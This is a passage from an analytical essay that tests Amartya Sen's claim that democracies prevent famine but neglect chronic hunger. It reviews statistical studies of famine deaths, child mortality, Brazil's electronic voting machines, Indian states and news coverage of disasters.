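De Waal argued in the 1990s that, besides elections and a free press, a country needs an "anti-famine contract", a right that a popular movement has won and can force the government to honour. Indian nationalists won something like this through their long campaign over famine under British rule. Rubin thinks Malawi had such a contract too, because food was a constant subject of its politics and its constitution mentioned access to food. He concludes that Malawians starved because their government depended on donors who didn't answer to Malawian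 voters.

This is mostly convincing, but it understates the responsibility of Malawi's politicians. Better accountability might have stopped well-connected people from emptying the grain reserve. Prosecutors pursued some of them and the president replaced his agriculture minister, but only after the grain was gone. Elections gave the government a reason to care about hunger once people were starving, but did much less to make it look after the reserve in an ordinary year, when few voters had reason to think about it.

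### What the counts can show

Five cases can show that famine is possible in a democracy, but not how likely it is. To estimate the likelihood, we need to count famines and compare the number with how common democracies were.

Plümper and Neumayer compared famine deaths in democracies and autocracies across 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000. In their 2007 working paper, they counted 35 cases in which a country had famine deaths in a given year, nine of them in democracies. This is weaker evidence against Sen than it may seem, because 23 of the 35 cases killed fewer than 1,000 people each. The average death toll was 43,000 in democracies and 82,000 in autocracies. Each average depends heavily on one famine: Sudan in 1988 for democracies, and Bangladesh in 1974, with 1.5 million deaths in their data, for autocracies. Without those two famines, the averages are about 17,000 in democracies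 and 25,000 in autocracies.

Slightly less than a third of the countries were democratic, so we would expect about 11 of the 35 cases to be in democracies by chance. The actual number was nine, too close to 11 for us to conclude much. On these raw figures, democracies were hardly better than autocracies at avoiding famine deaths altogether.

Democracy has a larger role in the statistical model, which controls for civil war, income, population and how many people each famine affected. Each step up a seven-point scale of political rights is associated with roughly half as many deaths. The effect is weaker on Polity, another common measure of democracy, and in a simpler version of the model it could easily be chance. The result for food aid is more secure. In democracies and non-democracies alike, aid was associated with fewer deaths when famine affected a larger share of the population, but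 the effect was about four times as strong in democracies. That supports the theory, and it also fits Malawi, where a democratic government received too little aid.

Plümper and Neumayer (2009) published the study in *World Development* under the same title and with the same main conclusions. The published text seems slightly more cautious on one point, the effect of moderate food aid in democracies. In the working paper, such aid stops famines "from becoming mortal", while in the article, as The Journalist's Resource quotes it, the aid prevents "substantial famine mortality".

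Poor data remain a problem for the analysis. To test how much errors might matter, Plümper and Neumayer reran the model a thousand times, each time randomly changing about 15 per cent of the death tolls by up to half. The results held up, but each run changed only about five of the 35 tolls, and real errors can be much larger. The lowest and highest figures for Malawi differ by a factor of more than 200. The sample also begins after Bihar and China's great famine. It leaves out North Korea because too many of the other figures were missing, though hundreds of thousands of people starved there under a dictatorship in the 1990s.

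Hueberli's count for the World Peace Foundation is much more favourable to Sen. It covers 22 famines and severe food crises in Africa since independence, and classifies the governments using V-Dem, a project in which experts rate countries' political institutions. Thirteen took place in closed autocracies, which have no meaningful elections, and eight in electoral autocracies, whose elections aren't free. The other was in Nigeria, a democracy whose institutions were too weak for V-Dem's top category, liberal democracy.

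One in 22 sounds like overwhelming evidence, but it is only a share of famines. Africa had few democracies for much of this period, so most famines would have happened under autocrats even if elections made no difference. To know whether democracies did better, we need the number of famines for each year that a country spent as a democracy. Hueberli covers about 2,500 country-years but doesn't say how many of them were democratic. The answer changes the conclusion a good deal. Suppose that elections had no effect and every country-year carried the same risk. This is how often one or none of the 22 famines would fall in a democracy by luck:

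| Democracies' share of country-years | Chance of one famine or none in a democracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 34% |
| 15% | 14% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 25% | 1.5% |

The result would be only mildly surprising if the true share was 15 per cent, but luck would be a poor explanation if it was 25 per cent. Even then, the calculation treats the 22 famines as separate events, although several struck the same few countries. Seventeen of the famines also came during armed conflicts, so democracies may have had fewer famines partly because they had fewer wars, or because countries at peace find it easier to stay democratic.

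The count also depends on which governments qualify as democratic. Plümper and Neumayer's data count Sudan's government in 1988 as democratic because it scored above 6 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10. Hueberli lists only one famine under a democracy, Nigeria's, so if he included Sudan's famine, he must have classified its government as an autocracy. The two studies use different measures of democracy. Polity mainly measures the rules for choosing a government and limiting its power, and Sudan's rules were good on paper. V-Dem gives more weight to how elections and civil liberties work in practice, and Sudan would probably score worse on that because war kept many southerners from voting.

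Malawi and Niger raise the same problem. De Waal treats both as famines in relatively free countries, but neither can be among Hueberli's democratic cases. If we added them to his list and counted Sudan as a democracy, democracies would have had four famines out of 24, or 17 per cent, which might be no lower than their share of country-years. Hueberli's data are compatible with a strong protective effect, but they can't establish one until somebody settles how to classify these cases and calculates that share.

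### When a democracy is "functioning"

In his best-known wording, Sen said that famines don't happen in a *functioning* democracy, so his defenders can easily reply that Sudan was falling apart, Malawi couldn't pay its own bills and Nigeria didn't control its north-east.

However, Sen's own standard for democracy was not very high. Daniel points out that the sentence in *Development as Freedom* gives Zimbabwe as an example of a functioning democracy, alongside India and Botswana. Robert Mugabe had ruled Zimbabwe for almost two decades by then, and his party had almost no opposition in parliament. Sen may have been wrong about Zimbabwe, since other passages in the book require more than one party. But if Mugabe's government was democratic enough to support Sen's claim, it is hard to see why Malawi's should not be a counterexample.

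The reply is reasonable when it rests on evidence other than the famine itself. Journalists often couldn't reach north-eastern Nigeria in 2016, so one of Sen's conditions was missing where it was needed. But another commenter on Daniel's post used the famine as the evidence, and proposed that no country with a famine can be called a functioning democracy. That would make Sen's claim true by definition, so it would give no reason to expect elections to prevent famine.

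The conditions that Sen set out in 1998 are a fairer standard, and Malawi met them about as well as most poor democracies do. If Malawi had a famine, the claim that no democracy has ever had a famine of any size is false, and Bihar may be a second counterexample. The more careful claim, that no democracy has had a large famine, holds in both cases unless the highest estimates are right. Sudan is the main difficulty for that claim. It met Sen's conditions in Khartoum but hardly at all in the south, so a defender of Sen has to argue that the failure to meet them in the south is what matters.

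That seems a good answer, but it changes the claim. The claim is now that elections and newspapers protect people whose votes matter to the government and whose troubles it hears about, and that a country can be democratic for some people and not for others. This version could still be wrong, for instance if famines in democracies struck well-represented groups as often as marginal ones.

### Famine among people without a vote

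The people who died in the Bengal famine of 1943 had almost no power over the government that could have saved them. Britain was a democracy, and a British government would hardly have survived 3 million deaths from hunger in Yorkshire. Bengal had an elected provincial ministry, but only a minority of adults could vote for it, and the governor and the viceroy answered to the British government. Sen's conditions exclude colonies, so Bengal is not a counterexample to his claim. The exclusion isn't circular, because we can tell that India was a colony without knowing about the famine.

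The Irish famine of the 1840s is a less clear-cut case. Ireland was part of the United Kingdom and sent members to parliament, though very few Irish people could vote. Daniel takes the famine as an old lesson that a democratic government can let people starve if it can separate them from the citizens it cares about. Neither Ireland nor the United Kingdom as a whole was a democracy by modern standards, so Sen can exclude this case too. But the Irish had more representation than the Bengalis did, and it did not prevent the famine.

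Gaza may be a recent case of a democracy failing to prevent famine. In August 2025 the IPC's review committee found that there was famine there. Israel rejected the finding and objected to how the committee had judged malnutrition. In an earlier essay for the World Peace Foundation, de Waal had grouped Gaza with famines that strike a "targeted minority", a description Israel would not accept. If the committee was right, this was a famine among people who can't vote in Israeli elections, in a territory where Israel controlled most of what came in. Israel has competitive elections and a press that criticises its ministers, but any electoral pressure to let in more food had to come from Israeli voters, whose country was at war with the group that governed Gaza.

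## The view that democracy also reduces chronic deprivation

If elections protect people whose votes a government needs, poor voters ought to gain more from them than protection from famine. They also vote in ordinary years, when a politician could win their support by building a clinic. This suggests an objection to the second half of Sen's view. If democracy reduces everyday child deaths and undernutrition, then democracies in general don't tolerate chronic deprivation, and India's neglect of it needs an explanation specific to India.

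Before 2006, most researchers who tested whether democracy reduces child deaths thought that it did. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues, for example, estimated that dictatorships had 10.3 more infant deaths per 1,000 births than democracies. Michael Ross then argued that the true difference was close to zero, and the dispute has continued since.

### The missing dictatorships

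Ross (2006), in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?*, mainly criticised earlier studies for leaving out countries, which made dictatorship look worse for children than it was. In 2000 the world had 168 independent countries with more than 200,000 people, but the studies whose coverage he lists included between 51 and 135 of them, and missing data often reduced the number further. Autocracies had more gaps in their data than democracies, and the autocracies with the most gaps tended to be those where children were doing well, such as Cuba, Oman and Saudi Arabia. The 26 autocracies with the most gaps had nearly twice the income per head of the other 54, and their child mortality fell by 47 per cent between 1970 and 2000, compared with 39 per cent in the rest.

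Ross argues that autocrats have no voters demanding statistics, so they produce them mostly when the IMF or the World Bank asks. These bodies ask countries that need their help, so successful dictatorships publish fewer figures. Saudi Arabia, for example, needed less help than Zambia. Ross also gives two reasons to doubt that the successful dictatorships lied about their figures. UNICEF and other agencies check official figures against independent surveys. And a government that hid child deaths in 1970 should have shown unusually slow progress later, as measurement improved, whereas these countries progressed unusually fast. This is a decent answer, though a government that got better at hiding deaths could also appear to progress fast.

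The earlier studies also did not account for worldwide trends. Child mortality was falling almost everywhere as cheap health measures spread, and democracy was spreading at the same time, so the two could look related even if neither affected the other. The studies also did not account for lasting differences in geography and history, which may influence both a country's politics and its health. Ross removed the average worldwide change in each five-year period and compared each country with itself at other times. He then filled in the missing figures, 18 per cent of the data, with statistical estimates based on the reported figures.

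After these corrections, democracy's effect almost disappeared. It was statistically significant in one of 15 tests with different mortality data, which is about what chance would produce. Even if that one result is right, going from complete autocracy to complete democracy would lower a country's child mortality only as much as five weeks of the decline already under way. Ross also looked at the 44 countries that made a single clear transition to democracy between 1970 and 1999. Infant mortality fell by 10.7 per cent in the five years before the transition and by 7.4 per cent in the five years after.

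The result doesn't depend entirely on the estimated data, because the effect also disappeared from the original data once Ross compared each country with itself over time. But that comparison discards a lot of information. India was a democracy for nearly the whole period and Saudi Arabia never was, so neither provides much evidence about what happens when a country's political system changes. The comparison relies on countries that did change, many of which had been democratic for only a few years. Ross acknowledges that this method tends to hide the effects of anything that changes slowly.

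Ross accepts that democracies spend more on health and education, but he thinks much of the money benefits people who aren't poor. Suppose a government opens a free clinic in a provincial town, and families who used to pay a private doctor take most of the appointments. Health spending has risen, but the number of children seeing a doctor has barely changed. Infant deaths occur mostly in the poorest fifth of households, and a party can win a majority without them, so voters may get the health care they ask for while the children most likely to die get very little.

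### Decades of democracy

John Gerring, Strom Thacker and Rodrigo Alfaro suggested in 2012 that researchers had been looking for the effect too soon. They tested whether a country's level of democracy in a given year and its accumulated democracy over the past century each predicted infant mortality. According to the abstract in DemocracySpot's *Does Democracy Improve the Quality of Life for its Citizens?* (2012), they found "only slight evidence" for the yearly level and substantial support for accumulated democracy. In a passage from their article that The Society Pages quotes, they agree with Ross that a country's current type of government has no strong relationship with its later infant mortality.

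A delay is plausible, since it takes years to train nurses and build water systems. But countries with a century of democracy differ from others in many ways, so it is hard to be sure that democracy made them healthier. Ross had also tested a historical measure, based on the number of years a country had been democratic since 1900, and found no reliable effect. His disagreement with Gerring's team is therefore not only about how long democracy takes to work.

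In a 2019 article in *The Lancet* on 170 countries, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues also studied accumulated democracy, but they looked at adults. They found that life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, rose by about 3 per cent in the ten years after a country became democratic. Democratic experience had a particularly strong association with lower death rates from heart disease. The difference between adults and children may be related to funding. Foreign donors fund much of the work against childhood infections in poor countries, so people in dictatorships can benefit from it too, whereas treating high blood pressure for decades requires a health system that the country itself maintains. The evidence is hard to reconcile with Sen's view because heart disease is a very undramatic cause of death. But the study compares countries, and healthier populations may also be better at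 keeping their democracies.

A newer study finds an effect but makes it very small. Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of democracy on population health*, compared countries that became democratic between 1960 and 2010 with countries that stayed undemocratic throughout. His main analysis covers 84 of the former and 39 of the latter. He used the countries that never changed to estimate the health trends that all countries shared, and allowed each country to follow those trends to a different degree. The estimated effect of becoming democratic shrinks at each step:

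| What the estimate adjusts for | Life expectancy | Infant mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +6.6% | about −30% |
| Income and trade | +1.4% | about −10% |
| Income, trade and shared health trends | +0.7% | about −1% |

If life expectancy is 60, a gain of 0.7 per cent is about five months. The final estimate for infant mortality is too uncertain to rule out an effect of zero with much confidence. Adjusting for income may also hide part of democracy's effect, if democracy makes countries richer and wealth makes them healthier. However, most of the reduction in the last row comes from adjusting for the shared trends, because Vu gets nearly the same result when he adjusts for them alone.

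Vu also found that the effect differs greatly between countries, and that health is slightly worse in the first few years after a transition. The average may therefore combine countries where democracy helped children a good deal with others where it did nothing.

### Calories and height

Child deaths are an indirect measure of hunger, because vaccines can save a badly fed child. In 2011, Lisa Blaydes and Mark Andreas Kayser looked instead at the average number of calories people ate. They reasoned that rich people can own most of a country's land but can't eat most of its food, so if the average rises a lot, many ordinary people must be eating more.

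Poliscidata's *Democracies Turn Growth Into More—and Better—Calories Than Autocracies* summarises research on how well different governments turned economic growth into food. Democracies did better than autocracies, but so did hybrid regimes, which combine democratic and autocratic features. Full democracies did better than hybrid regimes only in calories from animal products, such as meat and milk. Gains in animal calories are weaker evidence about the poor, because a growing middle class can eat much more meat before reaching any biological limit.

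Rask and Rask, in *The Impact of Regime Type on Food Consumption in Low Income Countries*, set out a competing theory in which autocrats keep food prices low to prevent unrest in the cities. This could raise average calories without helping rural labourers, who may even lose work if farmers get less for their crops.

Adult height is a long-term measure of childhood deprivation, because stunted children rarely make up all the height they lost. In *Voting Up?*, Batinti, Costa-Font and Hatton (2021) tracked the average height of men in 15 European countries from the mid-nineteenth century and estimated that the arrival of democracy added about 0.7 centimetres. Though too small to notice in one man, an average gain of this size across a generation suggests that many children had healthier early years. It is less certain whether a similar effect would appear in a poor country today.

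### Children of the same mother

Even accurate national averages can mislead. If poor women start having fewer babies after a country becomes democratic, its infant mortality will fall even if no baby is any safer. Kudamatsu (2007), in *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, avoided this problem by using surveys from 28 African countries that asked women about the births and deaths of all their children. He could then compare babies born to the same woman before and after democratisation.

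In the version published in 2012, infant mortality was about 1.2 percentage points lower among babies born after democratisation, a fall of roughly 12 per cent of the average rate. This effect is much larger than Ross or Vu would lead us to expect. In the abstract on DemocracySpot, *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?* attributes the fall to better public health services and says that families hadn't simply become richer.

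Comparing siblings rules out the possibility that Kudamatsu's result reflects a change in which women were having babies. But younger siblings are born when medicine is more advanced and their mothers are older, so he still needs countries that didn't democratise to show how much would have changed anyway.

Carmen Jacqueline Ho, Marie Christelle Mabeu and Roland Pongou reached a compatible conclusion in 2026, using data on African infants from the same families between 1960 and 2016. Poliscidata reports that democratisation narrowed the health gap between more and less vulnerable infants, apparently through better access to public services. If so, Ross's account, in which middle-class families take most of the benefit, doesn't fit Africa well, though it could still be right elsewhere. African countries often started with very high infant mortality and few services, so the first clinics may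 have saved many lives even if they weren't especially aimed at the poor.

### Brazil's voting machines

The best evidence that poor people's votes affect their children's health comes from a change Brazilian officials made to speed up vote counting. In the early 1990s, 23 per cent of Brazilian adults couldn't read or write a simple note, yet voters had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot with only written instructions. In 1998, voters in the state of São Paulo had to choose among 1,265 candidates for the state legislature and vote for four other offices on the same day. Officials threw out a great many ballots because they were blank or filled in wrongly.

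The new electronic machines had a keypad like a telephone's. A voter typed a candidate's number, saw the candidate's photograph and pressed a button to confirm. If no candidate had that number, the machine displayed a warning. Brazil didn't have enough machines for everyone in 1998, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got them.

Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, used this cut-off to measure the machines' effect. A town with 41,000 voters should be much like a town with 40,000, so any sudden difference between towns on either side of the line probably came from the machines. He found that they raised the number of valid votes for state legislatures by more than 10 per cent of turnout. The increase was 15 to 18 percentage points in the less literate half of the municipalities and 9 to 11 in the rest. Left-wing parties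 also gained. The newly counted voters already had the right to vote, and many had been going to the polls before their votes were counted.

Fujiwara tested whether this changed policy by comparing states, because state legislators decide much of the spending on health. Suppose 80 per cent of voters in one state live in large municipalities, and 30 per cent do in another. In 1998 the first state gets most of its machines and the second gets fewer. By 2002 every town has them, so the second state sees the bigger change that year. If counting poor people's votes raises health spending, spending should grow faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002.

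Fujiwara estimates that the change in voting raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points, and health spending by 34 per cent over eight years. He also estimates that, among mothers who hadn't finished primary school, the proportion who saw a health professional at least seven times during pregnancy rose by 7 percentage points. The proportion of their babies born weighing less than 2.5 kilograms fell by half a percentage point, from an average of 7.7 per cent. He found no such effects among better-educated mothers, who were more likely to use private doctors.

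Another cause is hard to think of, because it would have to favour one group of states for four years and the other group for the next four, and help only the less educated mothers. Fujiwara also found no similar pattern in general economic conditions or in spending by municipal governments, which had a different election timetable. There are only 27 states, so the size of the effects is less certain than their direction. Half a percentage point is also only one baby in 200, although low birth weight is a crude measure and may miss other benefits.

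Brazil had elections and universal suffrage both before and after 1998, so by most of the measures that Ross and Vu rely on, it didn't become more democratic that year. Cross-country studies may find so little effect partly because they count a country as democratic whether or not its poorest citizens can cast a valid vote. *Electoral Authoritarianism and Human Development* (2019) cites earlier research in which extending the vote to women and the poor raised social spending, and Fujiwara's result fits that pattern well.

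It also casts doubt on part of Sen's explanation. He thought chronic hunger went unpunished largely because it gave newspapers nothing to report and the governing elite found it tolerable. Brazilian politicians did not need a scandal about small babies to spend more on prenatal care. But voters may not have been thinking about birth weight. In a 2011 survey, 57 per cent of Brazilian women named waiting times or the difficulty of being seen as the main problem with the public health system. A mother knows how long she waited for a doctor, even if she can't easily tell that her baby is small because she lacked prenatal care. Politicians could therefore win her vote by shortening the wait, which could also help her baby.

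### Kerala and the rest of India

Counting poor people's votes can't be the whole answer for India, where they have long voted in large numbers on ballots that show each party's symbol. Some Indian states have prevented chronic deprivation far better than others. They share a constitution, a national parliament and much of the same press, and each elects a state government that is responsible for most public health services. Comparing them therefore gives useful evidence about what matters besides elections.

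The state of Kerala is the usual example of success. India's National Family Health Survey for 2019–21 found that about 23 per cent of young children were stunted in Kerala, compared with 43 per cent in Bihar. Fewer than 10 in every 1,000 babies died in their first year in Kerala, compared with more than 40 in Bihar. Income explains some of this difference, but Gujarat is also much richer than Bihar, and Gujarat's stunting rate was still above the national average.

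Supporters of an electoral explanation can point to Kerala's politics. Its voters elected a communist government in 1957, soon after the state was formed, and for decades coalitions led by the communists and by the Congress party competed closely and often replaced each other. Voters expected schools and clinics, so both coalitions had to promise them. A rural health centre without a doctor could embarrass the government in Kerala, though such centres were normal in much of northern India.

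But Kerala had advantages before it had democratic elections. The monarchs of Travancore and Cochin, princely states that later made up much of Kerala, expanded schooling, and missionaries and lower-caste movements pressed for more. A larger share of women could read there than in other parts of India. Later, many families also received money from relatives working in the Gulf. So Kerala shows that an elected government can go a long way towards ending chronic deprivation, but elections may not achieve as much in a state without a similar history. Even in Kerala, around 16 per cent of young children were still wasted in 2019–21.

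In India as a whole, the same series of surveys found that stunting fell slowly and wasting hardly changed. The share of children under five who were stunted fell from about 48 per cent in 2005–06 to 38 per cent in 2015–16 and 36 per cent in 2019–21, or by less than one percentage point a year. Wasting was about 20, 21 and 19 per cent in the three surveys, and the latest rate is nearly three times the current world figure. Wasting often signals a sudden crisis, but in India it has been this common for years without a famine. The UN's 2025 hunger report estimated that about 12 per cent of Indians, or some 170 million people, were undernourished in 2022–24. That estimate comes from a model of how much food people can get, so it needn't follow the same trend as measurements of children.

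A fall from 48 to 36 per cent means that millions of children escaped stunting, and it would be wrong to say that Indian democracy did nothing about chronic hunger. But it is hard to credit elections with the fall, because India held them throughout the period and also became much richer.

### A weaker response, and often a slower one

Brazil shows that elected governments can act on chronic deprivation. Sen never denied this, and he had used Sri Lanka to show how much a poor democracy could do. A defensible version of his view is that elections produce a weaker, and often later, response to chronic harm than to famine. Most of the evidence fits this. Vu finds a small average effect, Gerring and his colleagues find that the benefits take a long time to appear, and India has been reducing stunting at a pace that no government would accept for famine relief. Maharashtra's drought relief, by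 contrast, reached its peak within three years of the first failed rains.

The main evidence against the claim that democracies respond slowly to chronic deprivation again comes from Brazil, where health spending rose within one term of the state legislatures. Poor voters wanted something that legislators could supply quickly, and richer voters had no strong reason to block it. Chronic deprivation may last longest where one of those conditions is missing, for example when families don't know what would help their children or when the remedy takes twenty years.

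These studies measure how many children die, or how well people eat, under different governments in fairly ordinary years. None of them directly compares how a government responds to a sudden harm with how it responds to a steady one. A democracy could have low child mortality because it built good clinics decades ago, and still do very little when malnutrition slowly gets worse. To test Sen's contrast properly, we would need to compare how the same government responds when need rises suddenly and when it rises gradually.

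## Why governments respond more to sudden harms than to steady ones

India's state governments offer the closest comparison between responses to sudden and steady harms, because they face droughts and floods as well as lasting poverty. Research on these governments, television news and American disasters suggests that voters are most likely to punish a government for a harm when five conditions hold. No single study tests all five, so the list combines separate findings and isn't an established theory.

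- The harm has a clear onset. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief*, found that American television networks usually ran their first story about a foreign disaster within days of its start.
- Voters can see the harm, or read about it. Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, found that Indian states did more about bad harvests where newspapers had more readers.
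- Voters can identify a government that is responsible. Cole, Healy and Werker (2012), in *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?*, found that Indian voters blame the parties in power for the effects of bad weather, and spare opposition politicians.
- There is a known remedy, which voters recognise when they get it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness is worth about $15 in the future damage it prevents.
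- The victims' votes matter to the government. Besley and Burgess found a stronger response in states with higher turnout, and Plümper and Neumayer explain why a government may do nothing when relief would lose it more votes than it wins.

The Maharashtra drought met all five conditions, while child stunting in the same villages met only the last. Most harms fall in between. For example, the scattered starvation deaths in Kalahandi were visible enough for newspapers to cover, but officials could blame each one on an illness.

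### An incumbent who wants voters to know he helped

In Besley and Burgess's model, voters can't see what kind of politician they have elected. An altruistic incumbent always does as much as he can for people in need, a selfish one does nothing, and an opportunistic one helps only if it improves his chances of re-election. The model is mainly about the opportunistic incumbent, because elections can't change how the other two behave.

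Fewer than half of voters are vulnerable. In any term a share β of them are in need, perhaps because their harvest has failed, and the incumbent chooses how much effort, e, to put into helping them. A vulnerable person who learns that the incumbent made an effort knows he isn't selfish, and votes for him because she may need help next term. Vulnerable people who learn nothing don't vote. Everyone else votes on ideology, and the incumbent can't fully predict how they will vote.

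So the incumbent gains votes only from people who find out what he did. How many find out depends partly on media activity, denoted m in the model. Vulnerable people who aren't currently in need can learn of his effort only from the media. Those in need can also see it for themselves, for instance when a relief shop opens in their village, so more of them find out.

The opportunist keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost him as much as it adds to his expected benefit from holding office. This happens when

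A × [β × pₑ + (1 − β) × qₑ] = 1.

Here pₑ is how much one more unit of effort raises the share of needy people who find out, and qₑ is the corresponding increase for vulnerable people who aren't in need. A combines everything else that makes a vote worth winning. It is larger when the incumbent values office more, more people are vulnerable, more of them vote, and the other voters are easier to predict.

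Besley and Burgess don't say exactly how fast people learn, but an example helps to show what the condition means. Suppose that a share m√e of the unaffected find out, and k times as many of the needy. The square root means that each extra unit of effort informs fewer new people than the one before. We can then solve for effort:

- One more unit of effort informs an extra m/(2√e) of the unaffected and km/(2√e) of the needy.
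- Putting these into the condition gives √e = (A/2) × m × [1 + (k − 1)β].
- Effort is therefore proportional to [m(1 + (k − 1)β)]².

Suppose vulnerable people who are in need are three times as likely as those who are not to find out what the incumbent has done, so that k is 3. When 10 per cent of vulnerable people are in need, 1 + (k − 1)β is 1.2, and when 40 per cent are, it is 1.8. That is 1.5 times as large, so effort is 1.5², or 2.25, times as high. The incumbent makes more effort because more people will find out about it.

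If k is 1, the needy are no more likely to find out than anyone else, and β drops out of the formula. The incumbent then makes no extra effort when more people fall into need. A mother whose child is stunted may be close to this position, because she can't see what a cleaner water supply has done for his height. Her need then gives the incumbent no additional way to win her vote.

Even with k at 3, effort rises less than need. Four times as many people need help but effort is only 2.25 times as high, so if effort translates directly into relief, each person gets 44 per cent less. A government can therefore respond strongly to a disaster and still give each victim less help than it would in a smaller one.

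Doubling m, the media term, quadruples the government's effort at any level of need and also makes it respond more when need rises. With m at 1, raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the expression in the formula from 1.44 to 3.24, a gain of 1.8. With m at 2, the same rise in β increases it from 5.76 to 12.96, a gain of 7.2. In India, Besley and Burgess looked for this larger response to the same shock.

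The formula assumes the election is close enough for effort to affect who wins. An opportunist who is certain to win or lose does nothing, however many people are starving. With k at 3, the formula also works only while m√e is below a third, because the share of people who find out can't exceed 1. Beyond that, every needy person already knows what he did, so more effort can't inform more of them. A different learning curve would change the multiples, though usually not the direction.

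Besley and Burgess's model is less convincing on political competition. They conclude that an incumbent with a smaller advantage will try harder. But in their equations, reducing his expected support also narrows the range of possible results, which makes each vote more likely to decide the election. If he became less popular and the result stayed just as uncertain, his effort wouldn't change unless he had previously been certain to win.

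### The test in sixteen Indian states

Besley and Burgess tested the model on India's sixteen main states from 1958 to 1992. State governments ran relief operations and distributed subsidised grain through ration shops. Besley and Burgess measured need by a state's food grain production per person and its crop damage from floods. For each state and year, they compared these with the grain distributed and the money spent on relief. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

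When food production fell by 10 per cent, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed 1 per cent more grain, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28 per cent more. Similarly, states with higher circulation increased relief spending more in response to the same flood damage.

Neither grain response is large. The states produced an average of about 218 kilograms of grain per person a year and distributed about 20. At those averages, a 10 per cent fall in production is a loss of nearly 22 kilograms per person, and distributing 2.28 per cent more grain replaces less than half a kilogram. Families had other sources of food, such as private trade, and Maharashtra relied mainly on paying wages. So the result is better evidence that newspapers strengthen a government's incentives than that ration shops alone could have prevented a famine.

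States with many newspaper readers may also differ in other ways, such as having better-educated voters or more competent officials. Besley and Burgess found, however, that state income had no clear effect on either kind of help. They also found that the effect of newspapers came entirely from local-language newspapers, which are more likely to report on a flooded district than English or Hindi ones. If education or general development were the cause, English and Hindi newspapers would probably have shown some effect too.

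They also used newspaper ownership to predict circulation, since newspapers owned by political parties tended to have fewer readers. The results were still present when they used only the differences in circulation that ownership predicted. This evidence is less persuasive than the result for local languages, because a state where parties own many newspapers may have unusual politics in other respects.

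Higher turnout and stronger political competition also made states more responsive to bad harvests and floods, though the evidence on competition is weaker for floods. States distributed about 15 per cent more grain in election years and the years just before them, but they didn't respond more strongly to a shock of the same size in those years.

States with more newspaper readers also distributed more grain in ordinary years, which complicates using these results to explain why chronic hunger persists. A 1 per cent increase in circulation was associated with 2.4 per cent more grain, so newspapers might seem to make governments act on steady need as well.

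But the extra grain doesn't seem to have followed chronic need. Besley and Burgess found that grain distribution was unrelated to the share of people in poverty, after allowing for the same state and year differences. They add that the ration system is widely thought to help people through short crises but to be too small to affect chronic poverty. So a state could distribute more grain every year and still do little for its hungriest people.

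The same governments distributed more grain when harvests fell, but apparently not when poverty rose. This is the closest the study comes to directly comparing sudden and steady need. It is not strong evidence, because Besley and Burgess mention the poverty result only in a footnote, without giving the estimate. A real response to poverty might also be hard to detect if grain distribution itself reduced poverty.

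A larger relief budget doesn't guarantee that help reaches the people who need it. Tarquinio (2020) compared drought relief in three Indian states with official measures of need. She found a positive link between relief and farm production, but also signs that governments had misallocated some of the relief.

### Which disasters make the news

Newspapers can inform voters only about harms that journalists choose to report. Eisensee and Strömberg checked whether the main American television networks covered each of 5,212 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002. They then estimated how many people each kind of disaster would have to kill to have the same chance of coverage, holding constant the country and the number of people affected.

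| Disaster | Share covered by the networks | Deaths needed to match one volcano death | Share that received US relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

A food shortage would therefore have to kill 38,920 people for every person killed by a volcano. The article's introduction rounds this to 40,000 and misleadingly attributes it to drought, for which the estimate is only 2,395.

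The figure is much less precise than it looks. The data include only 38 food shortages, and the networks covered about 3 per cent of them, or roughly one. In the underlying estimates, ten times as many deaths raise the chance of coverage by about 14 percentage points. With equal deaths, a food shortage's chance of coverage is 64 points lower than a volcano's, so it needs between four and five tenfold increases in deaths for the same chance of coverage. If the true gap were 54 points, which is well within the margin of error, a food shortage would need about 7,400 times as many deaths as a volcano.

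The method also undercounts news coverage of slow disasters. Eisensee and Strömberg counted a story only if it appeared between two days before the recorded start of the disaster and 40 days after. That is long enough for an earthquake, but people in a food shortage may not start dying in large numbers for months. They also excluded wars, and with them many widely reported famines. The exact ratio is therefore not very reliable, though the error would have to be very large for food shortages to be as newsworthy as volcanoes.

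More recently, Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a broadly similar pattern in 135 million articles published since 2016 by news organisations in 123 countries. Foreign disasters got more attention when they were earthquakes, accidents or wildfires than when they were floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. Floods can arrive within hours, so speed can't be the only thing that attracts journalists.

These results don't necessarily contradict Sen, who thought famine was too dramatic for newspapers to ignore. Eisensee and Strömberg point out that famines are among the least newsworthy natural disasters, but Sen was comparing famine with chronic hunger, which isn't in their data because it has no starting date. He was also mainly interested in how Indian newspapers reported on India. An Indian newspaper could find a famine there much more interesting than ordinary malnutrition, even if an American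 broadcaster found it less interesting than a volcano.

News coverage seems to affect what governments do. In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people in India on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US government sent no relief. A storm of similar size had struck India about a year earlier, when there was less competing news. The networks reported that one, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released relief money.

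Two storms could differ for many reasons, so Eisensee and Strömberg used events such as the Olympic Games to test whether competing news generally reduces disaster relief. The Olympics take up time on the evening news but don't make an earthquake in Peru any less severe. They found that a disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people as one at another time to have the same chance of American relief. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points for disasters that the networks would cover only when there was little other news. The average effect over all disasters is unlikely to be more than 16 points, because the worst disasters get relief anyway and many small ones never do.

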